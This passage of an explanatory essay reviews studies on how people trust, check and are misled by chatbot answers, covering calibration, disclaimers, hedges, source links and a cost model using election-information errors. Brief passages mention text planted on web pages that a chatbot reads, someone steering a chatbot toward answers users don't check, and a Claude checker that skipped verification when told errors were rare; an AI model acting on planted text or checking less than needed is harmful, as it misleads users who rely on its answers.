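A good record also made more difference for the LLM than for human advisers. When the LLM had been right on all four earlier questions, it persuaded 90% of people on the last one, compared with 55% when it had been right on two. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the first question, before there was any record, the LLM persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. People seem to start with high trust in what an LLM writes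 and lower it only when they learn of mistakes. This looks more like Reid's account of trust than Hume's, though most participants had presumably used chatbots before and may have based their trust on that experience.

### What readers infer from the wording

A user without feedback could avoid many mistakes if the wording of an answer showed how likely it was to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the wording conveys about that likelihood.

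An LLM assigns a probability to each word it might write next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can measure the model's confidence as the probability it assigns to the letter it chooses. For short written answers, Steyvers and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Users normally don't see these probabilities. In the study, 122 people saw only the question and the model's answer with its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

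Steyvers and colleagues then compared the model's confidence with the readers' using two measures. *Calibration error* is how far confidence is from accuracy. They grouped answers with similar confidence, calculated the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If readers give 90% to ten answers and only six are right, that group's error is 0.30. *Discrimination* is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1. Discrimination is close to what Lee and See call resolution.

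| | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: readers | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| **PaLM 2** | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had fairly good information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached readers. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers than other readers.

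Some of the readers' overconfidence comes from the choice of questions, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o got 63% of the questions in the experiment right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. A reader who expected it to be right 85% of the time would have been correct about the larger set but overconfident in the experiment. The choice of questions doesn't as easily explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a reader who expects too much of every answer can still be more confident in the right ones.

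In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations of different lengths, which began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. Readers adjusted their confidence according to the opening phrase. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling the two apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence that gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

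The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's real confidence. To test the effect of honest wording, they kept only the ratings where the phrase matched that confidence. Discrimination then rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they chose the cutoffs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cutoffs they tried was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still better than the 0.59 readers managed with ordinary explanations.

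But knowing which answers to doubt did not help people answer correctly. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Honest wording did not improve their answers because they didn't know enough to find better ones. It would be more help to someone who can look up the answer or ask a pharmacist.

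### Planted mistakes and real ones

Shaw told Dolan that the puzzles demonstrated the problem clearly but didn't fully represent how people use AI in ordinary life. The problem could be smaller or larger in everyday use than the puzzles suggest.

Chatbots rarely get half of ordinary questions wrong, so people will adopt fewer wrong answers overall than they did in these experiments. But they may accept a larger share of the wrong answers they do get, since an adviser with a good record is more persuasive. Suppose one chatbot gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and its users accept 70% of those, while another gets 5 wrong and its users accept 90%. Users of the first adopt 35 wrong answers and users of the second adopt between 4 and 5, so the second chatbot does much less harm overall.

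Whether people accept a wrong answer also depends on the kind of mistake. Shaw and Nave planted errors that people find tempting, and Marcoccia and colleagues asked about details that few viewers would remember. Almost no baker would believe a chatbot that said to put a cup of salt in a cake. But people mostly ask about things they don't know, and Jones and colleagues found that people are easiest to mislead when they don't know the answer. When people were only 50% confident in their own answer, false arguments worked about as well as true ones, while at 90% confidence, true arguments had an advantage of about 17 points.

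A laboratory setting may also make a chatbot seem more reliable than it would elsewhere. Like Grice's listeners, participants could assume that researchers who put a chatbot next to a puzzle expect it to be useful. Jones and colleagues partly countered this by telling participants that the adviser could be wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first study, participants left the chat closed almost half the time, so they can't have felt much pressure to use it.

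Location seems to matter less. In Shaw and Nave's third study, which took place entirely online, unpaid people followed 80% of the wrong answers they saw, the same share as in the university laboratory.

These experiments also kept participants from checking answers elsewhere, which is the best defense against wrong ones. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Jones and colleagues excluded people who admitted to using it. Some participants would surely have caught more errors with a search engine. But Yazan and colleagues let people search, and their participants still did far worse when the chatbot was wrong.

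## How does an expectation turn into more or less harm?

Expecting mistakes protects people only if it changes what they do. They can check more answers or reject more of them, but both have drawbacks. A simple formula shows how much either is worth. It covers mistakes but not malicious answers, because it assumes that nobody chooses which answers will be wrong.

### The cost of an answer

| Symbol | Meaning |
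|---|---|
| **e** | Share of answers that are wrong |
| **v** | Chance that the user checks an answer |
| **d** | Chance that a check catches a mistake, if there is one |
| **s** | Loss from acting on a wrong answer |
| **c** | Cost of one check |
| **r** | Share of right answers that the user rejects |
| **u** | Loss from rejecting a right answer |

The expected cost per answer is:

e(1 − vd)s + vc + (1 − e)ru

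The user adopts a mistake unless they check the answer and the check catches it. The chance of both is vd, so e(1 − vd) is the share of answers that are mistakes the user adopts, and each of these does harm s. Checking adds vc, whether or not it finds a mistake. The last term, (1 − e)ru, is the harm from underreliance.

Expectation doesn't appear in the formula because it affects harm only by changing v and r. If Joan suspects every answer but checks and rejects as few as Ruth does, a chatbot's mistakes will harm her just as much.

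### A thousand voters

The formula works well for questions about how to vote, because they have right answers and mistakes can do real damage. States United's *AI and Elections* warns that a voter who gets information for the wrong year or state can miss a deadline, submit an incomplete application or go to the wrong polling place.

Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterm elections. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong about a stated fact, so e was about 0.14.

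Suppose 1,000 voters each ask one such question, 140 of them get a wrong answer, and a check catches 70% of mistakes. If 10% of the voters check, they catch 7% of the mistakes, and about 130 people adopt a wrong answer. If 60% check, they catch 42%, and about 81 people adopt a wrong answer. The checking and detection rates are only illustrations, since the test measured the chatbots and not the voters.

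Many of these mistakes would do no harm. Innovating for the Public Good judged that 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. About 55 people would adopt one of these harmful mistakes if 10% checked, and about 34 if 60% did.

Which chatbot people use can matter more than whether they check its answers. Innovating for the Public Good found mistakes or old information in a third of Claude's answers to voting questions, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's users would adopt 93 mistakes per 1,000 answers if only 10% of them checked, while Claude's users would adopt 100 even if they all checked, because users who check still miss some mistakes.

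Anthropic disputes the figure for Claude, arguing that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used a connection meant for developers (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026, summarizing an NPR story). Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had compared these answers with ones from Claude's website and found them similar. The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Another study found nearly a third of voting answers "incomplete or outdated" (reported in Nix, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, 2026).

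### When a check is worth the trouble

Users don't know e, so they have to go by the error rate they expect, q. A check is worth making when the expected loss it prevents, q·d·s, is greater than the burden of checking, c.

Suppose going to the wrong polling place wastes an hour, and looking up the address on the state's website takes five minutes. If the check catches 70% of mistakes, it saves time on average when the chance of a wrong answer is above about 12%. At the real error rate of 14%, checking is just worthwhile. A voter who expects an error rate of 5% will reasonably skip the check, and that decision is wrong only because the estimate is too low.

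Voters could easily pick up that belief. Across all the election questions in the test, which also covered candidates and their policies, only 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. A voter who knew only how reliable chatbots were on elections in general would therefore underestimate the trouble they have with polling places. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) centers on this problem, in which users may know a model's average reliability from benchmarks or anecdotes but can't see how reliable it is on the question in front of them.

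Because there is a threshold, many differences in expectation also don't affect behavior. Voters skip the check whether they expect an error rate of 1% or 10%, and make it whether they expect 15% or 50%. Telling someone that chatbots are worse than they thought will change what they do only if it raises the error rate they expect above 12%.

The higher the stakes, the lower the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile. If a mistake would do a voter as much harm as losing ten hours, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 1.2%. Most people probably expect more mistakes than that. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the US, in which 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check its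 output at least some of the time. When people who expect mistakes don't check an important answer, it is probably because they underrate the stakes, find checking too much trouble or doubt that it would help.

Making checks easier can therefore have the same effect as making people more suspicious. If the chatbot linked to the right page of the state's website and the check took one minute, the threshold would fall from 12% to 2.4%, and the voter who expects 5% would check too. Similarly, *The Checking Problem* recommends that companies buying AI tools ask vendors whether the tool can detect its own errors and whether its citations can be traced, instead of how accurate it is.

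### Suspicion without a check that works

If checking never catches a mistake (d = 0), a user who checks every answer adopts as many mistakes as one who checks none, despite the extra effort. Yazan and colleagues found something close to this when people looked up questions on which the web itself was misleading.

The assumed 70% may be too high even for experts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

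If d is 0.3, raising the share of voters who check from 10% to 60% would prevent about 21 mistakes per 1,000 answers, compared with 49 if d is 0.7. But the physicians and teaching experts were judging work that required expertise. A voter who finds the polling place on an official website has a much more reliable check, so d could be close to 1.

Catching a mistake also doesn't give the user the right answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two likeliest answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. When the model was wrong, 61% adopted its suggestion. Those who rejected it were right only 28.9% of the time. The formula treats a caught mistake as harmless apart from the effort of checking, which is too optimistic for someone who has no better source.

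### What doubt costs

Most answers are right, so a doubtful user has many more chances to reject a right answer than a wrong one. In *EduPanel*, the experts who caught 44% of the errors also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. The table shows what would happen if a chatbot user had the same rates over 1,000 answers.

| Error rate | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Right answers rejected for each wrong one |
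|---|---|---|---|
| **14%** | 62 | 86 | 1.4 |
| **5%** | 22 | 95 | 4.3 |
| **1%** | 4 | 99 | 22.5 |

As chatbots improve, the same amount of doubt becomes less likely to reduce harm overall. At an error rate of 14%, it reduces harm if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.4 times as much damage as rejecting a right one. At 1%, accepting a wrong answer has to do more than 22.5 times as much damage. That could easily be true of a drug dose, but hardly ever of a film recommendation.

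The harm from rejecting a correct answer depends on what the person does next. A voter who doubts a correct deadline loses five minutes if they look it up. But if they decide that nothing can be trusted and stay home, they lose their vote, which is as bad as believing a wrong deadline.

Leaning toward suspicion may still be better than leaning toward trust. *Counting the Bandages* calculates how much time a worker loses by using a wrong belief about the error rate to decide how long to check. In its example, where finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, a worker who thinks mistakes are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per task, mostly to mistakes that get through. A worker who thinks they are ten times more common than they are loses only about seven minutes, in unnecessary checking.

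This asymmetry arises because the time lost to extra checking levels off, since even a very suspicious worker checks for only so long, while the damage from missed mistakes keeps growing. But the model assumes that checkers never raise a false alarm. It supports erring toward too much checking, but not rejecting answers without checking them.

### Who bears the harm

In the voting example, the voters adopt about 81 mistakes in total, whether each voter has a 60% chance of checking or 600 voters always check and 400 never do. But in the second case, the 400 who never check adopt 56 of those mistakes, or 69%.

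The divided group is more realistic, because Yazan and colleagues found that most people either always or never checked. The formula gives one reason for this: on questions of the same kind, every check gains or loses the same amount on average, so anyone whose expectation is above the threshold should always check and anyone below it never should. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* gets a similar result from a richer model, in which tiny differences in people's ability to catch errors can determine whether they check an AI system's work or accept it unseen.

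An average rate of checking hides this divide and can make people look more careless than they are. Suppose a man asks a chatbot 1,000 questions and 14% of the answers are wrong. A mistake would cost him $100 on 100 of the questions and $1 on the rest. With no checks, he can expect to lose $1,526. If each check has a 70% chance of catching an error, checking 60% of the answers at random reduces the expected loss to $885. Checking only the 100 important answers, 10% of the total, reduces it to $546.

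Ryser and colleagues note that people seem to check more when a mistake would matter more. A low rate of checking is therefore weak evidence of harm unless we also know which answers people left unchecked. This reassurance applies to honest mistakes, but someone steering a chatbot might target the answers people don't check.

### When better answers mean fewer checks

Suppose a new model lowers the error rate on voting questions from 14% to 5%. If 60% of voters still check the answers, the number of mistakes they adopt falls from 81 to 29. If the improvement makes them relax and only 10% check, the number falls only to 46.5, which is about a third less of a reduction than if they had kept checking.

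In this example, checking less could never cancel the whole improvement, because even 1,000 unchecked answers would contain only 50 mistakes. It can cancel the improvement for people who used to check very well. A pharmacist who checked every answer and caught 95% of the mistakes would have let through seven of the old model's 140. If she trusted the new model enough to stop checking, she would let through all 50 of its mistakes.

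Checking less when there are fewer mistakes to find can be sensible. In the model in *Counting the Bandages*, a worker keeps checking until the chance of finding a mistake no longer justifies another minute of checking. When the worker stops depends on the stakes and on how hard mistakes are to find. In the paper's example, about 0.85% of the finished drafts contain a mistake, whether the AI system was wrong in 10% of its drafts or 2%. The better system saves time, but the finished work is no more accurate until the system becomes so good that checking isn't worthwhile. The worker makes this trade knowingly, whereas *complacency* means checking less than the remaining mistakes justify.

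The idea comes from research on factories and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate a process because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to watch the machine for failures. She cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep watching something on which very little happens. She also thought operators would not monitor a system well if it had worked acceptably for a long time. Making them write down its readings would not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

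In the formula, this is a fall in v. Bainbridge also expected d to fall, because operators who no longer do the work lose the skills they need to recognize a failure and deal with it. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most operator training.

Experiments a decade later gave some support to her view of monitoring. In Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, even the group that did better missed nearly half of the system's failures. A chatbot user has an easier job in one respect, because they can check each answer as it arrives and don't have to watch a display continuously.

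The evidence on chatbot users is less direct. If people trust an LLM from the start and lose that trust only when they learn of its mistakes, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a better model gives them fewer reasons to lose it. But those experiments measured whether people accepted answers, not whether they checked them.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes how trust in an AI might reinforce itself. People judged whether AI answers about documents were true. Those who saw an LLM-written explanation relied on the answers more and trusted the AI more than those who had only the document. One interpretation is that they accepted more of the answers, concluded that the AI must be accurate, and would then look at later answers less critically. The experiment showed the higher trust, but the rest of the cycle is conjecture.

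*Counting the Bandages* tested the link between belief and checking more directly, with an AI system as the checker. A Claude model reviewed short business briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it looked up figures in every brief and no mistakes got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Complacency would produce this pattern, but a model that does the arithmetic in its instructions is poor evidence of how people behave.

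People may also be slow to notice when a system gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants made diagnoses with the help of an AI system that became less reliable partway through. Afterward, only 12.5% mentioned the decline, and 37.5% reported it when asked directly whether the system had changed, though their trust fell slightly. The system was not a chatbot, but chatbot users face a similar problem when they move from a subject the chatbot handles well to one it doesn't.

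None of these studies followed the same people while their chatbot improved, so we can only guess how far v falls as e falls. People may also ask a better chatbot more questions. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) suggests that beliefs about what AI can do affect whether people ask for its advice more than whether they follow it. If the error rate fell to 5% and voters who check 10% of answers then asked three times as many questions, they would adopt about 140 mistakes, up from 130. They would also get nearly 2,000 more right answers.

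A chatbot's good record can justify checking its answers less, but building that record takes longer than most people would guess. Someone who has checked 50 answers and found no mistakes can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%. That is low enough to stop checking answers about polling places if a mistake wastes an hour and a check takes five minutes. The voter who stands to lose the equivalent of ten hours would need about 250 correct answers in a row, all checked and all to the same kind of question.

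## Does telling people to expect errors reduce the errors they adopt?

People who expect chatbots to make mistakes may check answers for that reason, or they may just be careful people who tend to both doubt and check. Surveys can't separate these explanations, but researchers can do so in an experiment by warning a random group of users and counting the wrong answers that warned and unwarned users adopt. They also need to count the right answers people reject, because a warning that made everyone stop using chatbots would prevent these mistakes but also eliminate the benefits.

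### The line under the chat box

Whatever the question, chatbots commonly keep a disclaimer on the screen, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The disclaimer should lead people to expect more errors, and so to check more answers or accept fewer.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three written cases, students chose between two diagnoses, then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis. A randomly chosen group saw the warning displayed prominently. According to a review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), the warning made no difference to how students took the advice.

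Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not making a mistake, and the result doesn't specifically concern wrong advice. The students had probably also seen the line many times in ChatGPT. The trial suggests that repeating a familiar line does little, but it can't show how the line affects someone reading it for the first time.

Longer warnings do change people's opinions of LLMs. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 American adults five sample health conversations with a chatbot. Some saw only a line saying that AI can make mistakes. The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of LLMs with an example of a bad answer. Trust in LLMs for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 without the cards and 2.73 with them. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general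 risks. Explaining how LLMs come to make such errors had no clear further effect.

But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use an LLM for health questions (3.85 out of 5 with the cards, 3.97 without). People who learn that LLMs are less reliable than they thought may have good reason to feel less sure, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the cards failed.

The drop in trust was also broad. People who read the cards thought LLMs were less competent and less honest, and were less willing to give them personal information. The cards reduced their preference for LLMs over web search for medical questions and for help in living with an impairment, but had no clear effect on their preference for LLMs as emotional company. Nobody had to act on the conversations, so the experiment did not count wrong answers.

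Even when a warning lowers people's trust in AI, it may not protect them. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues, who discredited AI as a source before people read misinformation that an AI had written. People trusted AI less afterward, but the misinformation influenced them about as much. Blanchard and colleagues point out that companies that post disclaimers usually advertise the same products as reliable.

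### A disclaimer on every answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both overreliance and underreliance. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the law school admission test, showed them advice from GPT-4o that was right about half the time, and let them answer again. One group saw a reminder to verify the advice at the end of it, another saw doubtful words highlighted, and a third had to work out which answer the advice supported. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

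| Form of the advice | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 56% | 34% |
| **With a disclaimer** | 44% | 29% |
| **With doubtful words highlighted** | 38% | 48% |
| **With the final answer left out** | 37% | 42% |

Only the disclaimer reduced both kinds of error. With it, people accepted right advice 1.62 times as often as wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times without it.

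This is the best result for a disclaimer in these experiments, but it could easily be luck. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio with the one for plain advice twelve times, across two tasks and several definitions of reliance, and only this comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The disclaimer made no clear difference to the ratio in the second task, where people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans a jar held. It also did not clearly improve people's final scores on the logic questions.

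If the effect is real, it may be because people can check a logical argument by rereading the question, but can't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. However, people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as those who didn't, which counts against this explanation. The disclaimer's position may also matter, because a reminder at the end of an answer reaches people just as they decide. Bo and colleagues doubt the effect would last, since people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary.

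### Why a general warning is a blunt tool

A general warning may make a user reject more answers, but it doesn't help her choose which ones. If a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and she rejects 16 at random, she can expect to reject one or two wrong answers and 14 or 15 right ones.

Now suppose the chatbot marks seven of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones as doubtful. If she rejects only the marked answers, the same number as she rejected before, she avoids seven mistakes and loses nine right answers. In Lee and See's terms, a general warning can improve her calibration, but only information about particular answers directly improves her resolution.

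A general warning can still help users tell right answers from wrong ones if it makes them check. Such warnings should therefore help most where checks are easy and reliable, as with questions about polling places, and least where people can only accept or reject the answer.

The same distinction applies to slanted answers. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used both a general warning that LLMs may be biased and a specific warning about which way this LLM's answers would slant.

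### The vanishing medical disclaimer

Chatbots also used to include warnings in their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested 17 LLMs released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions based on common internet searches. They counted the answers that included an explicit disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice.

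| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| **2022** | 26.3% |
| **2023** | 12.4% |
| **2024** | 7.5% |
| **2025** | 0.97% |

The trend is clear, though the 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2025 figure is an average of four. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the later answers may have been more cautious than the table suggests. They also tested the models through an interface meant for developers, and the same models may answer differently on the companies' own websites.

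Even GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where one might have mattered most, compared with 80.7% of its answers about mental health. A parent's question about fever syrup would fall in the first group.

These findings weaken the argument that users have been warned. Judge Cason thought a reader like Riehl would doubt ChatGPT partly because Riehl had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. If answers hardly ever contain a disclaimer, that argument depends on the terms of use and the line under the chat box, which is the same whether the user asks for a drug dose or a film recommendation. A company that builds its own chatbot on one of these models also decides whether to show such a line. Users may well know that chatbots make mistakes in general, but they are rarely reminded of it when they ask about medicine.

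It is less clear whether losing these disclaimers does much harm. Sharma and colleagues studied models, not users, so they can't show that a disclaimer made anyone rely less on an answer. A disclaimer that appears in four out of five answers about mental health does little to help users tell good advice from bad. The disclaimers on medical images were somewhat more informative. GPT-4 Turbo added one for 34% of mammograms overall, but for 52% of those in the most suspicious category, which could at least have helped users see when a mistake would be especially serious.

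### Answers that sound unsure

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer by *hedging*, as in "I'm not sure, but". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". Even the small change from "I'm pretty sure it's" to "I'm pretty certain it's" raised reliance from 52% to 80%.

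In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot's hedges help people answer correctly. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from Microsoft's search chatbot, half of which were wrong. For some of these people, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but"). Everyone could search the internet. The table shows how often people answered wrongly.

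| | When the chatbot was wrong | When the chatbot was right |
|---|---|---|
| **No chatbot** | 35% | 22% |
| **Chatbot without hedges** | 67% | 12% |
| **Chatbot with impersonal hedges** | 60% | 11% |
| **Chatbot with first-person hedges** | 52% | 10% |

First-person hedges from the chatbot reduced overreliance by about 15 points without increasing underreliance, but people who saw them still did much worse on questions the chatbot got wrong than people who had no chatbot. By comparison, payment and feedback together reduced overreliance by 22 points in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

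Surprisingly, the hedges helped even though the researchers had placed them at random, so that they were as likely to appear on right answers as on wrong ones. They probably helped by making people check. People in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for about 34% of the hedged answers, compared with 23% of the others. A search can show whether an answer is right, even if the hedge that prompted it was placed at random.

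Random hedges would do much worse with a more accurate chatbot. In the impersonal group, a hedge improved people's accuracy by 15 points when the chatbot was wrong but reduced it by 12 points when the chatbot was right. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, hedging every answer would prevent about 15 mistakes and cause people to reject about 105 right answers.

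A hedge is therefore useful only if it matches the model's actual confidence. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that did this helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

The data from Kim, Liao and colleagues show little sign that hedging some answers leads people to take the others as guaranteed. When the chatbot was wrong and did not hedge, people who had seen impersonal hedges on other answers were right 33% of the time, the same as people who never saw a hedge. Those who had seen first-person hedges were right 44% of the time, so these hedges may have made them more careful in general.

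First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the chatbot (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). A company that wants people to keep using its product has a reason to avoid hedges, even if they prevent mistakes.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A long answer may contain one wrong figure among twenty right ones. Highlighting the words to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities lets users check those words and leave the rest.

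Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested this on people using an LLM to choose between cars. They colored only numerical measurements, red for low confidence and, in one version, green for high confidence. One task was likely to produce a wrong figure in which the model had low confidence. Bo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that highlighting reduces overreliance.

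Their own experiment went less well. Highlighting cut the share of wrong advice that people accepted from 56% to 38%, but the share of right advice they rejected rose from 34% to 48%. That increase could be due to chance, but people also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice.

The difference may come from what the researchers highlighted. A word's probability can be low because the model is uncertain about a fact, such as whether a figure is 150 or 180, or only because another word would do as well, such as "large" for "big". Bo and colleagues highlighted any word with a low enough probability, so a sound argument could contain red highlights unrelated to its truth. Those highlights would act much like a general warning.

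### Links to sources

Links work differently. They don't suggest that an answer is wrong, but they make it easier to find out.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions on obscure facts. Everyone saw an LLM's answer to each question, and half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search for anything else.

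| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 78% | 33% |
| **An explanation** | 83% | 22% |
| **Links** | 68% | 27% |
| **An explanation and links** | 77% | 20% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links made them accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, which a general warning rarely does.

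But chatbots usually explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with links. In that comparison, links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only six points. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When a wrong answer came with links, people gave the right answer 37% of the time if they clicked one and 24% if they didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They still kept the wrong answer in most cases, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

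Links to irrelevant pages could do harm. Some participants wrote that just having sources made an answer seem more credible, and readers who never click can't tell whether the pages are relevant. The phrase "I'm not sure" might encourage people to click. In a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, people opened the source 70% of the time after seeing that phrase and 30% of the time without it, but only six people took part.

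Some wrong answers also came with explanations that contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Many readers evidently missed the contradiction or didn't mind it.

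### Teaching people where the tool fails

Training could teach people where a chatbot tends to fail, which is more specific than a general warning but broader than a mark on a single answer. A user who knows that a chatbot is good at summarizing contracts but often invents court cases can trust the summary and look up the cases. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues report that a 2023 experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested descriptions of an AI system's typical failures. The descriptions helped people catch the system's errors and rely on it more appropriately in three domains. They consider such targeted information more promising than general warnings, though the evidence comes from few studies.

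Teaching people to use a chatbot doesn't necessarily teach them when to doubt it. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's ability. According to Harvard, 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI got it right, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and only 60% of those who had also received an overview of prompt engineering (writing good instructions for a model).

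Better instructions can't help much with a problem the model can't solve, and the overview may have made the consultants more confident in the results. The experiment is therefore only an indirect test of teaching people to expect errors, but it shows that an introduction to AI can leave people more vulnerable.

More training doesn't guarantee that people will resist errors either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy program. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors still reasoned worse than those who got error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the program helped.

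Lessons about specific weaknesses also go out of date. Someone who learned from Willison's warnings in 2023 that ChatGPT fails at arithmetic, and never tried it again, would now reject answers that are nearly always right. This training has to be repeated as models change. Having the model itself mark doubtful answers avoids that problem, as long as the marks stay accurate.

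## Do users suspect malicious answers, and does suspicion protect them?

Most Americans distrust the companies that make chatbots. In a CNN poll published in June 2026, 69% had only a little trust, or none, that AI developers would act in their users' interest (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). Gallup also found that most Americans have little or no trust in businesses' use of AI.

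But people can distrust a company without expecting any particular answer to be slanted. A woman may think OpenAI will misuse her data or put her out of work, and still take its chatbot's advice on laptops as impartial. Someone else may trust OpenAI completely and never consider that a stranger could have planted text on a web page the chatbot reads. Joan's suspicion about the syrup was more specific than the one in the CNN poll, since she thought somebody might have paid for that reply.

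The Center Square, a news service, asked a question closer to hers. Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026) reports that 57% of American voters had little or no trust in AI to give accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. This question is at least about answers, but it combines "accurate" with "unbiased", so the result doesn't show how many people expect mistakes and how many expect propaganda.

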